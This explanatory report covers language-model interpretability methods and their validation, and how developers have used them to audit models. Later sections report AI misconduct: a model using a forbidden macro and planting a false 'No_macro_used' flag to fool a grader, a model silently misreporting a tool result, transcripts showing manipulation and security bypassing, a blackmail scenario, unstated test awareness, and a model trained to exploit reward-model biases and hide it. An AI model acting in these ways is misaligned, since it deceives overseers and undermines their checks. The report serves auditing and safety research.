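An NLA generates up to 500 tokens for every token it examines, so running it on more than about ten thousand tokens is impractical. An auditor reviewing a day of a model's programming would have to choose a few parts to examine and could miss important ones.

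### Asking an activation a question

An auditor could directly ask a specific question about a model's internal states. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. In a typical training example, a hidden instruction tells the model being read to talk like a pirate, so the researchers know the right answer to a question about its tone. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) extended the training to yes-or-no classification questions and to predicting the words before or after an activation, and they call the resulting models activation oracles.

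In one test, Karvonen and colleagues used the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. The word was not in the prompt, so the oracle must have got it from the activations. That is a real advance, but an auditor would still get a wrong answer about four times in five. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that the oracles often guess wrongly and do not express uncertainty, because nobody trained them to.

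The wording of a question can influence an oracle's answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewording shifted the oracles' scores by about ten percentage points. In one test about bypassing electronic locks, an oracle gave a made-up explanation about making a brand name memorable. If an auditor asks whether a model represents its user as Russian, the oracle can produce a plausible answer from the question alone. An NLA receives no question, so if its output mentions Russian, the auditor has better evidence. But an NLA may omit what the auditor wants to know, so researchers use NLAs to find hypotheses and can use oracles to follow them up.

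Both methods use a second language model with extensive knowledge of its own. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, showed how this can mislead researchers. On tests from earlier work, such as naming a country's currency from an activation, a model given only the original text did at least as well as one given the activations. When the researchers tested cases in which the describing model had learned facts that the target model had not, it tended to report those facts as if they came from the target. An auditor using such a tool to find out what information a model contains could therefore get information from the tool instead.

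### The words a state is disposed to produce

In July 2026, Anthropic published a simpler way to get words from activations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which uses no second language model. It estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text.

Researchers first measure how a tiny change to an activation at one layer would change the activations at the final layer. The table of these effects is called the Jacobian. In any one prompt it depends heavily on what the model happens to be doing, so they average it over a thousand prompts and over all later positions in each. The result is one table, J, for each layer. To read an activation h, they calculate

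word scores = W × norm(Jh)

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling step, and W is the model's own table for turning a final activation into a score for every token. The reading is the list of highest-scoring tokens.

A layer with two numbers shows the idea, leaving out the rescaling. Suppose that raising the first number by 1 raises the score for "spider" by 3 in one context and by 1 in another, an average of 2. Suppose that raising the second number lowers the score by 1 on average. For the activation (2, 1), the score for "spider" is

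(2 × 2) + (1 × −1) = 3

If the average effects for "web" are 0.5 and 1, its score is 2, and "spider" ranks higher.

In one experiment, Anthropic researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the phrase "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" ranked high in the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" and left the rest of the activation unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar hidden step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

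The lens can also show several steps in order. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything down, 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42, and finally the answer, 49. People who monitor a model's chain of thought would miss this sort of silent reasoning.

### What happens without those words

Anthropic's researchers use the term "J-space" for the part of latent space that a few of these word directions can describe together. To find out what it does, they removed the ten strongest word directions at every token across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. With the widest range, Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered almost none of the questions with a hidden step. Its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of an unaltered Haiku 4.5. But it still wrote fluently, judged whether a text was positive or negative, found answers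 in a passage and did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions.

Removing these directions hurt the model's performance in mathematics much less when it could write out its working. The researchers suggest that writing out the steps replaces holding them in the J-space. If so, the lens would be most useful when the chain of thought is least informative, because a model that writes less has to hold more of its reasoning internally.

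However, most of the variation in the network's activations is outside the J-space. Only about 25 word directions are active at a time, and they account for at most 10% of it. Yet in one experiment, changing the J-space part of the model's representation of a concept, which held only 6–7% of the variation, put a new word among the model's top five answers 59% of the time. Changing the rest at the same strength did so 5% of the time. The J-space is therefore a good place to look for what a model could report, but activity outside it could still be harmful.

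An auditor has to be careful because a word in the lens can be irrelevant to what the model is doing. In an experiment with a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the model had to name the language or just continue the passage. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model called the language French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage after the same swap, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

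The lens can also miss important information. The model could end its lines at about the right width, so it must have kept some count of the characters, but numbers appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked about the count. Similarly, if an agent had learned to skip backups as routinely as it breaks lines, the lens might show nothing about backups when it skipped one. Nobody has shown that dangerous behaviour works like this, but a reading with no sign of danger cannot rule it out.

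The basic version of the lens covers only single-token concepts, and its readings from roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise. It also produces a list of words without showing how they relate. If "backup" and "delete" both rank high, the agent may be planning to delete the backup or checking that nobody has deleted it. An NLA would supply a sentence that connects the words, but the connection might be confabulated.

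### From a sentence to a test

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in words. Such a description seems to offer more than a probe's score or a list of words because it can state what a model believes or intends. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that good reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation. The description can lead the reconstructor to the right activation while being wrong about what that activation does, just as "the doctor by the window" can direct a listener to the right person even if that person is a nurse.

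Šekrst and Geld apply the same caution to the experiment with odd and even numbers. They accept that the activation affected the model's choice, but not that it must have been a belief about rewards. It might instead have represented the instructions, or a tendency towards certain outputs, and the edit would still have changed the numbers in the same direction. The difference matters a great deal to someone trying to predict what the model will do under different instructions, but hardly at all to a developer who only wants to stop the behaviour and so only needs to know what changes it.

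NLAs also seldom link a behaviour to its cause. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied cases where a particular change to a prompt was known to alter a model's behaviour. The NLA's text explicitly connected the cause to the behaviour in only 0.6% of these cases. It usually mentioned both, but readers had to infer the connection.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs to suggest hypotheses and then testing them by other means. Suppose an agent moves a company's records without making a backup, and an NLA's description indicates that the agent believed a backup already existed. If the description is right, the agent should make a backup when its instructions state that none exists. It should also become more cautious if researchers edit the description to remove the supposed backup and add the resulting direction to the agent's activations.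 If the agent skips the backup in both cases, the company has no reason to accept the NLA's explanation and should not give the agent access to the records until someone finds a better one.

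## How can we tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model?

An explanation can make sense and still be wrong, because a model may solve a problem in a way nobody would guess. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identified fish by the fingers of the people holding them. Someone who saw only the correct answers would probably have assumed that the models relied on fins and scales. Likewise, a person might skip a backup because they believe one already exists, but an agent might skip it for a different reason.

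Sharkey and colleagues treat validation as a separate step, after researchers have divided a network into parts and described what each part does. By their definition, people understand a network's decisions if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. An explanation has to imply something that could turn out false, such as what the model will do when researchers change one of its internal states.

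### Copying a state from one run into another

A common way to make such a change is activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find where the model handles the landmark, researchers take these steps:

1. Run the model on a similar prompt, "The Louvre is in", and save its activations.
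2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but replace one activation, such as the output of one multi-layer perceptron, with the saved one.
3. Let the later layers finish the computation, and compare the scores for "Rome" and "Paris" with those from an ordinary run.
4. Repeat with other activations.

Suppose "Rome" normally leads "Paris" by 4 points on the Colosseum prompt and trails by 4 on the Louvre prompt. If copying one activation from the Louvre prompt into the Colosseum prompt turns the lead into a deficit of 2, that is a shift of 6 of the 8 points separating the two prompts, so the activation carries much of the information about the landmark. If the lead only falls to 3.9, the activation carries hardly any.

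Researchers could instead set the activation to zero, a form of ablation. But this would also remove any information it held about the language of the prompt or the kind of answer required. Patching preserves this information because both prompts are in English and ask for a location. For the same reason, patching cannot identify which parts of the model process the language or the kind of answer. To find where the model represents the language, researchers would have to copy activations from an Italian version of the prompt.

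The direction of copying also matters. Copying a state from a run with the right answer into a run with the wrong one tests whether the state is sufficient to restore the right answer. Copying the other way tests whether the original state was necessary. Suppose either of two parts can supply "Rome" by itself. Breaking one doesn't change the answer, so a test of necessity misses both parts, while a test of sufficiency finds both. If the model needs the two parts together, the results are reversed.

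### Scoring a proposed mechanism

A circuit is a set of a model's parts that together produce some behaviour. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues proposed a circuit for one behaviour of GPT-2 small, an early language model. The model nearly always completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" rather than "John". The circuit consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which move information between tokens. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer later heads away from the repeated name, and a final group copies the remaining name to the output.

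Wang and colleagues judge a circuit by three criteria. It is faithful if it can do the task about as well as the whole model, complete if it contains all the parts the model uses for the task, and minimal if it contains no irrelevant parts.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, give a common formula for faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

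Here m is a measure of performance, such as the right answer's lead over the wrong one. G is the full model, C is the circuit with everything outside it ablated, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. Suppose that the full model scores 3.0, the circuit alone scores 2.6, and the fully ablated model scores 0.2. Then

faithfulness = (2.6 − 0.2) / (3.0 − 0.2) = 2.4 / 2.8 ≈ 0.86

The circuit therefore recovers about 86% of the performance that ablation removes. Wang and colleagues used a simpler measure that leaves out the ablated baseline, and found that their circuit achieved 87% of GPT-2 small's performance.

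Completeness is harder to test. If a circuit contains everything the model uses, then removing the same part from both the circuit and the full model should lower their scores equally. If removing one head cuts the circuit's score from 2.6 to 0.4 but cuts the full model's score only from 3.0 to 2.7, something outside the circuit must be able to compensate for the missing head.

Wang and colleagues found such backups in GPT-2 small. When they disabled all the heads they had first identified as copying the name to the output, performance fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, which then passed the completeness test when they removed parts at random or one group at a time, but not when they searched for the most damaging combinations. Some of those left the circuit and the model as much as 3.09 points apart, compared with the model's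 normal lead of 3.56.

The circuit did better on minimality. For every head, there were conditions under which removing it changed performance by at least 1% of the model's normal lead. So no head is completely idle, though some contribute very little.

### Why a high score may not carry over

A faithfulness score depends partly on what researchers put in place of the parts they remove. Wang and colleagues used average activations because zeros gave noisy results. If using zeros lowered the circuit's score in the worked example from 2.6 to 1.6 and left the other two scores unchanged, its faithfulness would fall from 0.86 to 0.5. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024) that scores are highly sensitive to such seemingly insignificant choices. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also reports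 that different metrics and ways of altering the prompt can lead to different conclusions about a model.

The score can exceed 1, so it is not a percentage either. A circuit in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) scored 3.48. A score this high means the circuit behaves quite differently from the model, which can happen when the circuit leaves out parts that work against the answer. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a set of 79 attention heads kept about 60% of a model's lead on its task, and a set of 189 heads did better than the intact model.

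Even a faithfulness score close to 1 applies only to the kind of prompt that researchers tested. Rai and colleagues gave models lists such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and asked what was in one of the boxes. In the model Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found from questions about the first item on the list scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth item, although a person would see both as the same task.

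Rai and colleagues repeated this comparison for 136 pairs of task variants across three models. In only 43 pairs, both circuits worked about as well on the other variant as that variant's own circuit did. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits transferred this well, and in 7 pairs neither did. Some of these failures may be small, because they counted any shortfall larger than the expected noise as a failure.

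A single faithful circuit can also combine two mechanisms. Researchers mixed addition problems with questions about boxes and searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that handled both. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as well as circuits found for each task separately. Those separate circuits were nearly useless on each other's tasks, scoring −0.17 and 0.12. Someone who saw only the combined circuit's scores might have concluded that the model used one general method for both tasks.

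### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotional situations. Some places matched by chance because the researchers had tested so many without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 10,000 tests on a dead fish will produce about 500 false alarms.

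*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has the same problem. Besides the misleading results from probes and SAEs, Méloux and colleagues cite evidence that heat maps can still look plausible after researchers randomize a network's weights. They also cite evidence that even causal methods can find apparent explanations in random networks.

Their own experiments show how this works for probes. They trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activations of BERT, an older language model, and did the same with 100 copies of BERT that had random weights. The probes on the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but they did not do significantly better than the probes on the random copies at any layer. A random network still turns different words into different activations, so a probe can learn that "awful" goes with bad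 reviews even though the network has learned nothing about opinions.

Some findings remained after the control. Probes identifying parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, still did significantly better on BERT's middle layers than on random ones. In another model, probes could estimate a place's location from the embeddings of its name alone, before the model had processed them. Random layers made the estimates worse, while trained layers improved them slightly. Comparing a model with random copies can therefore show which information the model computed and which was already in its input.

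Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They compared language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights) with randomised copies. For each SAE, a language model described 100 features and used the descriptions to judge which words activated them. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the descriptions scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones. When the researchers replaced the word embeddings with fresh noise each time, the scores fell almost to chance.

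However, features from random networks tended to respond to only one or a few words, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range of words in later layers. A feature that fires only on the word "Tuesday" is easy to describe and scores well, but it doesn't show what the model has learned. Heap and colleagues accept that the SAEs may have described the random networks faithfully, since even a random network does something simple with its input. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against the scores than against the SAEs.

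In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact but fixed parts of the SAE at or near random values. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They did about as well as trained SAEs in a test of causal editing (0.73 against 0.72), in which researchers use features to change particular facts in the model. A successful edit therefore shows that changing those features affects the output, but not that training the SAE discovered the units in which the model works.

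### Several mechanisms that fit equally well

Better statistics would have fixed the salmon study, but Méloux and colleagues think interpretability's deeper problem is non-identifiability, meaning that several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. More of the same evidence does not help to choose between them.

Suppose a system copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal parts, A and B, and outputs 1 if either part is 1. The explanations that it uses A, that it uses B, and that it uses both all reproduce the output perfectly. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle which one is faithful, because the two that involve only one part are equally simple.

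Interventions can show whether an explanation is faithful. If researchers set A to 1 while the input is 0, the system outputs 1, but the explanation that uses only B predicts 0, so it fails. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the explanation that uses only A. The right interventions are obvious in this toy system, but finding them is an unsolved problem in large networks, where backups may operate only in some contexts.

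In an earlier paper, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues counted the explanations of real, though tiny, networks. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and listed every possible circuit in the network. Of these circuits, 85 computed XOR perfectly by themselves, and they had an average of about 536 interpretations each as a sequence of simple logical steps. That gives more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

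They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two ways of computing XOR and searching for each in the network. They found another 159 matches, including some for each method, and every match passed a causal test perfectly. Enlarging the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

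These networks are tiny, and nobody can list every circuit in a language model. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, so there is no obvious reason to expect a unique explanation at larger scales. The problem may be less severe in networks that have to perform many tasks.

Two explanations can differ harmlessly if they always make the same predictions, as the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian descriptions of a mechanical system do. The choice matters when the explanations agree on every test so far but predict different behavior in new cases. Suppose an agent has always made a backup before changing a database. It might do so because its instructions mention backups or because the databases are labeled "live". If every test had both the instruction and the label, either explanation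 would fit. But if someone forgot to include the instruction for a live database, only the second explanation would predict a backup.

### Stronger evidence for an explanation

Random controls are often cheap. Researchers can repeat an analysis on a number of randomised networks and calculate

p = (1 + number that do at least as well as the real one) / (1 + number tried)

If none of 20 randomised networks matches the real one, p = 1/21 ≈ 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Many of the controls that Méloux and colleagues recommend do not require retraining the model. Researchers may only need to shuffle the labels or randomise one block.

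A circuit can pass a random control, however, without being specific to its task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for circuits for six tasks in five models. For most tasks, removing the circuit did more damage than removing a random set of parts of the same size and type. But when they built circuits from whole attention heads and perceptrons, removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage. With one method of finding circuits, the difference in accuracy was only 0.7 percentage points. These circuits contained parts that matter for nearly everything, so they revealed little about how the models did any particular task. Circuits built from single neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but differed greatly from one example of a task to the next.

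Predictions about new inputs are a better test because researchers can make them before seeing the result. If GPT-2 small finds the right name by ruling out the one that appears twice, repeating the right name too should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", where Mary was the right name. The model then rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John, the wrong name, the rate was only 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the increase. The test supports the general account, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully understand how the model handles these examples, and that people could have thought of them without knowing about the circuit.

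Agreement between independent methods would also help, but so far there is little. Li and Subramani used two methods to find circuits for the same tasks and measured their overlap as the number of shared parts divided by the number of parts in either circuit. For circuits built from heads and perceptrons, the average overlap was 0.23. When one of the methods was applied to two different tasks, its circuits had an overlap of 0.56. The choice of method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task. Both methods could be partly right if the model has redundant mechanisms, but a user who saw only one circuit would not know that another method had found a different one.

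When several explanations still fit the evidence, Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report all of them, along with how much the results vary across datasets and settings. They exempt exploratory research, which is meant to generate ideas rather than test them. Before the interventions on the toy system with two copies of the input, researchers could honestly report only that either part is enough to produce the output and that nobody yet knows whether the system uses both. An auditor needs to know which possibilities remain open, even if a single diagram would be more satisfying.

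In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (November 2026), Sanchez and Yu proposed TRUST, which grades interpretability methods on five tiers of evidence. They applied it to four methods. Iterative random forests (iRF) find combinations of factors, such as genes, that predict a biological outcome. CD-T finds circuits of attention heads, SPEX finds combinations of words that influence a language model's answer, and GCT describes the kinds of language that activate particular regions of the human brain.

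| Tier | Evidence required | iRF | CD-T | SPEX | GCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model predicts well, and the explanation is accurate and relevant to its users | Robust | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| 2 | Independent experts can check the explanations efficiently | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| 3 | Explanations are stable and mean the same to different people | Robust | Partial | Unaddressed | Partial |
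| 4 | The method works across many datasets and where the right answer is known | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| 5 | The explanations lead to new predictions that hold up in the real world | Robust | Unaddressed | Unaddressed | Robust |

The tiers would have caught many of the failures above. The second tier requires blinded review with negative controls, in which experts see meaningless results mixed with real ones. In a study of heart disease, biologists reviewed iRF's findings this way, and laboratory experiments later confirmed four of the five gene effects and interactions that the method suggested. However, iRF inspired the framework, and Yu helped develop all four methods, so people with no stake in the grades need to confirm them.

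A high grade on the fifth tier is also weak evidence of faithfulness. An experiment on heart cells can confirm that two genes interact, but the model could have predicted this in a different way than the explanation describes. GCT is graded "robust" on this tier even though Sanchez and Yu warn that its summaries can oversimplify or invent things, and so fail to reflect how the model works. The first tier, which covers accuracy about the model, and the fourth, which covers success on systems with known mechanisms, are more relevant to someone deciding whether to trust an AI's reasoning.

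### Faithful about one output, or complete enough to rule out a problem

Suppose researchers explain why an agent made a backup on Monday, and the explanation passes every test: patching changes the agent's behaviour as predicted, the circuit's faithfulness is close to 1, and random networks produce nothing similar. The company then has good reason to believe the explanation, but it still cannot rule out that something else in the agent would make it delete the records on Friday.

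Faithfulness scores say nothing about mechanisms that were inactive during the test. Suppose that a hidden mechanism acts on one prompt in 10,000 and that researchers test their explanation on 200 random prompts, the number in each of Rai and colleagues' test sets. The probability that even one of the prompts triggers the mechanism is

1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰ ≈ 2%

If one did, it would change the result on only 0.5% of the prompts, which could easily pass for noise. Completeness as Wang and colleagues define it doesn't solve this, because it concerns the parts a model uses for one task. To rule out a hidden problem, an auditor needs to know about every mechanism that could cause it, even on inputs nobody has tried.

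Tools that list a model's features without someone first specifying which ones to look for might help, but they may miss the rare features that matter most here. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. All four accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

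The two kinds of claim therefore justify different decisions. A faithful explanation of one bad output can be enough for a developer to find and fix the cause, even if most of the model remains unexplained. But giving an agent unsupervised access to a database requires evidence about how it will behave in untested conditions.

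## What have these tools revealed in models that people use?

Most practical results so far are explanations of particular faults. The best documented come from Anthropic's checks on its own models before release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe several cases in which auditors used a natural language autoencoder (NLA) to find out why a model had misbehaved.

### Two faults in Claude Opus 4.6

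Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages, including Russian and Arabic. One prompt that got a Russian reply mentioned vodka, but that word does not seem to explain the reply. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the auditors changed "vodka" to "champagne". The model seemed to have inferred from slight and misleading cues that the user's first language was Russian.

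The auditors then counted mentions of languages in the NLA's descriptions of five conversations that had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. Mentions of the reply's language appeared well before the model wrote anything in it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. If the NLA had been making up details, its descriptions would probably have included the wrong languages too.

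These readings suggested that someone might have translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language, which would teach a model to guess each user's "real" language. The auditors later found training examples of this kind. That is a strong check, because the data exist independently of the NLA and the guess could easily have been wrong. Retraining the model without those examples would be a stronger check, since finding them doesn't prove that they caused the behaviour. Anyone could have noticed the Russian replies without an NLA, but the NLA helped the auditors work out where to look for the cause.

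Opus 4.6 also sometimes ignored the output of its tools, which a user would be much less likely to notice. The auditors first found this through automated behaviour tests. In one test, they asked the model to use a code tool to calculate a sum. The correct answer was 491, but they had rigged the tool to return 492. The model's instructions presented tool outputs as hidden from the user, but also told it to report results accurately. It reported 491 and did not mention the conflict.

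The model reported 491 after the tool returned 492. It might have been deceiving its user, or it might just have relied on its own arithmetic. According to the NLA's descriptions, it had calculated 491 before it called the tool and then used that answer. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave the wrong report, so the auditors concluded that it had registered the discrepancy without planning to deceive anyone. An attribution graph supported part of this account by showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the question and influenced the reply more than the tool's 492 did.

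The graph provides good evidence about where 491 came from but little about intent. The auditors' conclusion about intent depends on where references to deception appeared in the output of a tool that often confabulates. The model's number was right in this case, but an agent that reported what it expected to find in a database instead of what its query returned would be a bad colleague, whatever its intentions.

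### Unwritten reasoning in Claude Mythos Preview

During training, a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, received a programming task that forbade macros (named shortcuts for longer pieces of code). The model used one anyway and added a line to its script that set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. It did not explain the line in its written output. The NLA described the line as a way to mislead a grader.

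A careful reader could have spotted the false statement in the script without access to activations. The NLA also suggested a motive, but the independent evidence for it is weaker than in the Russian case. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues followed up with the experiment in which Opus 4.6 chose even numbers because its instructions rewarded them. The result makes it plausible that a model can respond to a reward it never mentions, but the experiment used a different model and an artificial task, so it can't confirm what Mythos Preview represented when it wrote the script.

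Anthropic also used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on this model. *White-Box Interpretability*, a guide to the model's system card (the developer's report on a new model), describes an automated search for training transcripts in which a feature's activity was in the top 1% of its range. It found episodes of manipulation and of bypassing security. In another episode, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active as the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them. The label is a researcher's summary of what activates the feature, so it doesn't show that the model felt guilty.

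A search for the top 1% is a sensible way to decide what to read first. Somebody still has to read the results, because the search will always find something, even in a set of transcripts that show no bad behavior. The guide also reports that states associated with positive emotions, surprisingly, reduced the model's deliberation and increased its destructive actions.

### Counting unstated awareness of tests

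Developers who count how often a model writes that it is in a test will miss any suspicion it doesn't write down. To look for unwritten suspicion, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA on Opus 4.6's answers to 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. They picked 50 random tokens from each response and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. A response counted as aware if another model judged that at least one of its descriptions referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with this judge 97% of the time.

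By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote about being tested. For comparison, the researchers ran the same procedure on 50 ordinary coding conversations from inside Anthropic. It flagged two (4%), both about designing evaluations.

In one alignment test, the model learns that an engineer is about to retire it and that he is having an affair. In one example, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and did not mention a test, but an NLA description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Nobody can directly verify what the model believed, so the researchers changed things that should affect its belief and checked whether their measure of that belief moved in the same direction.

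The researchers first added a direction associated with being tested to the model's activations, which raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried. Subtracting the direction lowered it. This is limited evidence because the NLA was reading the same activations that the researchers had altered, so the result may show only that the NLA can detect the direction after it has been added.

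They also rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. For instance, a chemistry exam question became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made in the lab. Measured awareness stayed the same or fell in every case, as it should have, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

These rates can show that one evaluation arouses more suspicion than another, but a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model believed it was in a test 20% of the time. One reason is that the rule of 50 tokens is arbitrary. Suppose that one description in 1,000 wrongly mentions a test and that these errors are independent. The chance of flagging a response in which the model suspected nothing would be

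1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

With 200 tokens, the rate would be about 18% for the same model. The procedure can also miss awareness that the model expresses in writing. On the blackmail test, it gave a lower rate than the model's own writing did, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long. Even descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention it.

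The comparison with ordinary conversations is also imprecise. Two flags in 50 conversations are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation flagged just above 5% of the time may not differ from normal use.

Some descriptions named SWE-bench, a well-known programming benchmark, but the rates don't show whether such recognition changed what the model did. To measure that, researchers have to suppress the awareness, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports from that model's system card that Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios, and that its output mentioned suspicion of a test in more than 80% of them. When researchers steered the model away from this suspicion, it misbehaved in 0 to 5% of cases under most settings and in 8 to 9% under the worst. Steering along random directions had no such effect.

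The figure of roughly 8% is therefore the top of a range. Even that is lower than the previous model's rate of about 11%, and Anthropic thinks that recognising a test mostly reminded Sonnet 4.5 of its principles. For someone deciding whether to rely on a model, this experiment is more useful than a count of suspicious descriptions, because it estimates how much the test results overstated the model's good behaviour.

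### An audit with a planted fault

None of these cases shows how often an audit would find a fault that nobody had noticed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came closer to testing this with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had deliberately misaligned. Its training included documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, but one was a bias against advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

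The investigator was an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It questioned the model and, depending on the version of the contest, could also use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the training data. To win, it had to discover that the model knew its odd habits exploited errors in reward models, not just list the habits. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the investigator's reports, using rules that two of the researchers had tuned against their own grading of 22 reports.

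Agents with an NLA could find the root cause without access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA on the reply, and found descriptions that referred to known biases of reward models. SAEs did not reliably help in any version of the contest. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for exploiting a reward model.

In earlier work, SAEs helped only when researchers trained them on the same documents as the misaligned model, so they may have served mainly to search for incriminating text. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a series of research summaries, says the NLA's success without those documents answers this criticism. It concludes that NLAs are already worth using in audits before release, provided that auditors check their suggestions by other means.

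The result depends on some favourable conditions, though. The researchers read a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model biases. An NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the network mentioned individual biases but not the root cause. An auditor facing an unknown fault would have no hint about which layer to read. The invented study had also given the model a description of its own fault, which the NLA could put into words, whereas a fault that arose by accident might have no such description.

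The NLA was not always the best tool. It did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found. When agents could search just the documents from the first stage of training, they found the Oxford study almost immediately and the NLA added nothing. Anthropic built the model, the tools, the investigator and the judge, so a similar contest by outsiders would be valuable.

SAEs did better in OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad examples of one kind makes it misbehave more widely. Researchers compared activations before and after such training and found features for a "misaligned persona". OpenAI reports that strengthening these features made a model less aligned and weakening them made it more aligned, which is a causal test of the finding. Retraining on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore the model's good behaviour. The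 comparison probably helped, because the researchers could concentrate on features that had changed.

### Probes on live traffic

Unlike NLAs, probes need little enough computation to run on everything a model does. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the system that monitors the company's internal use of its models. Activation probes are "Layer 0". Above them are a model that reviews activity, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation, and people who can intervene. OpenAI researchers had been comparing designs for activation monitors since at least 2025, when Tillman and Mossing studied versions that use extra computation to improve on a simple linear probe (*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*).

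An example with invented numbers shows why a company would put a cheap probe in front of an expensive reviewer. Suppose that agents take a million actions a day, 100 of them harmful, and that a probe flags 90% of the harmful actions and 1% of the others:

(100 × 0.9) + (999,900 × 0.01) ≈ 90 + 9,999 = 10,089

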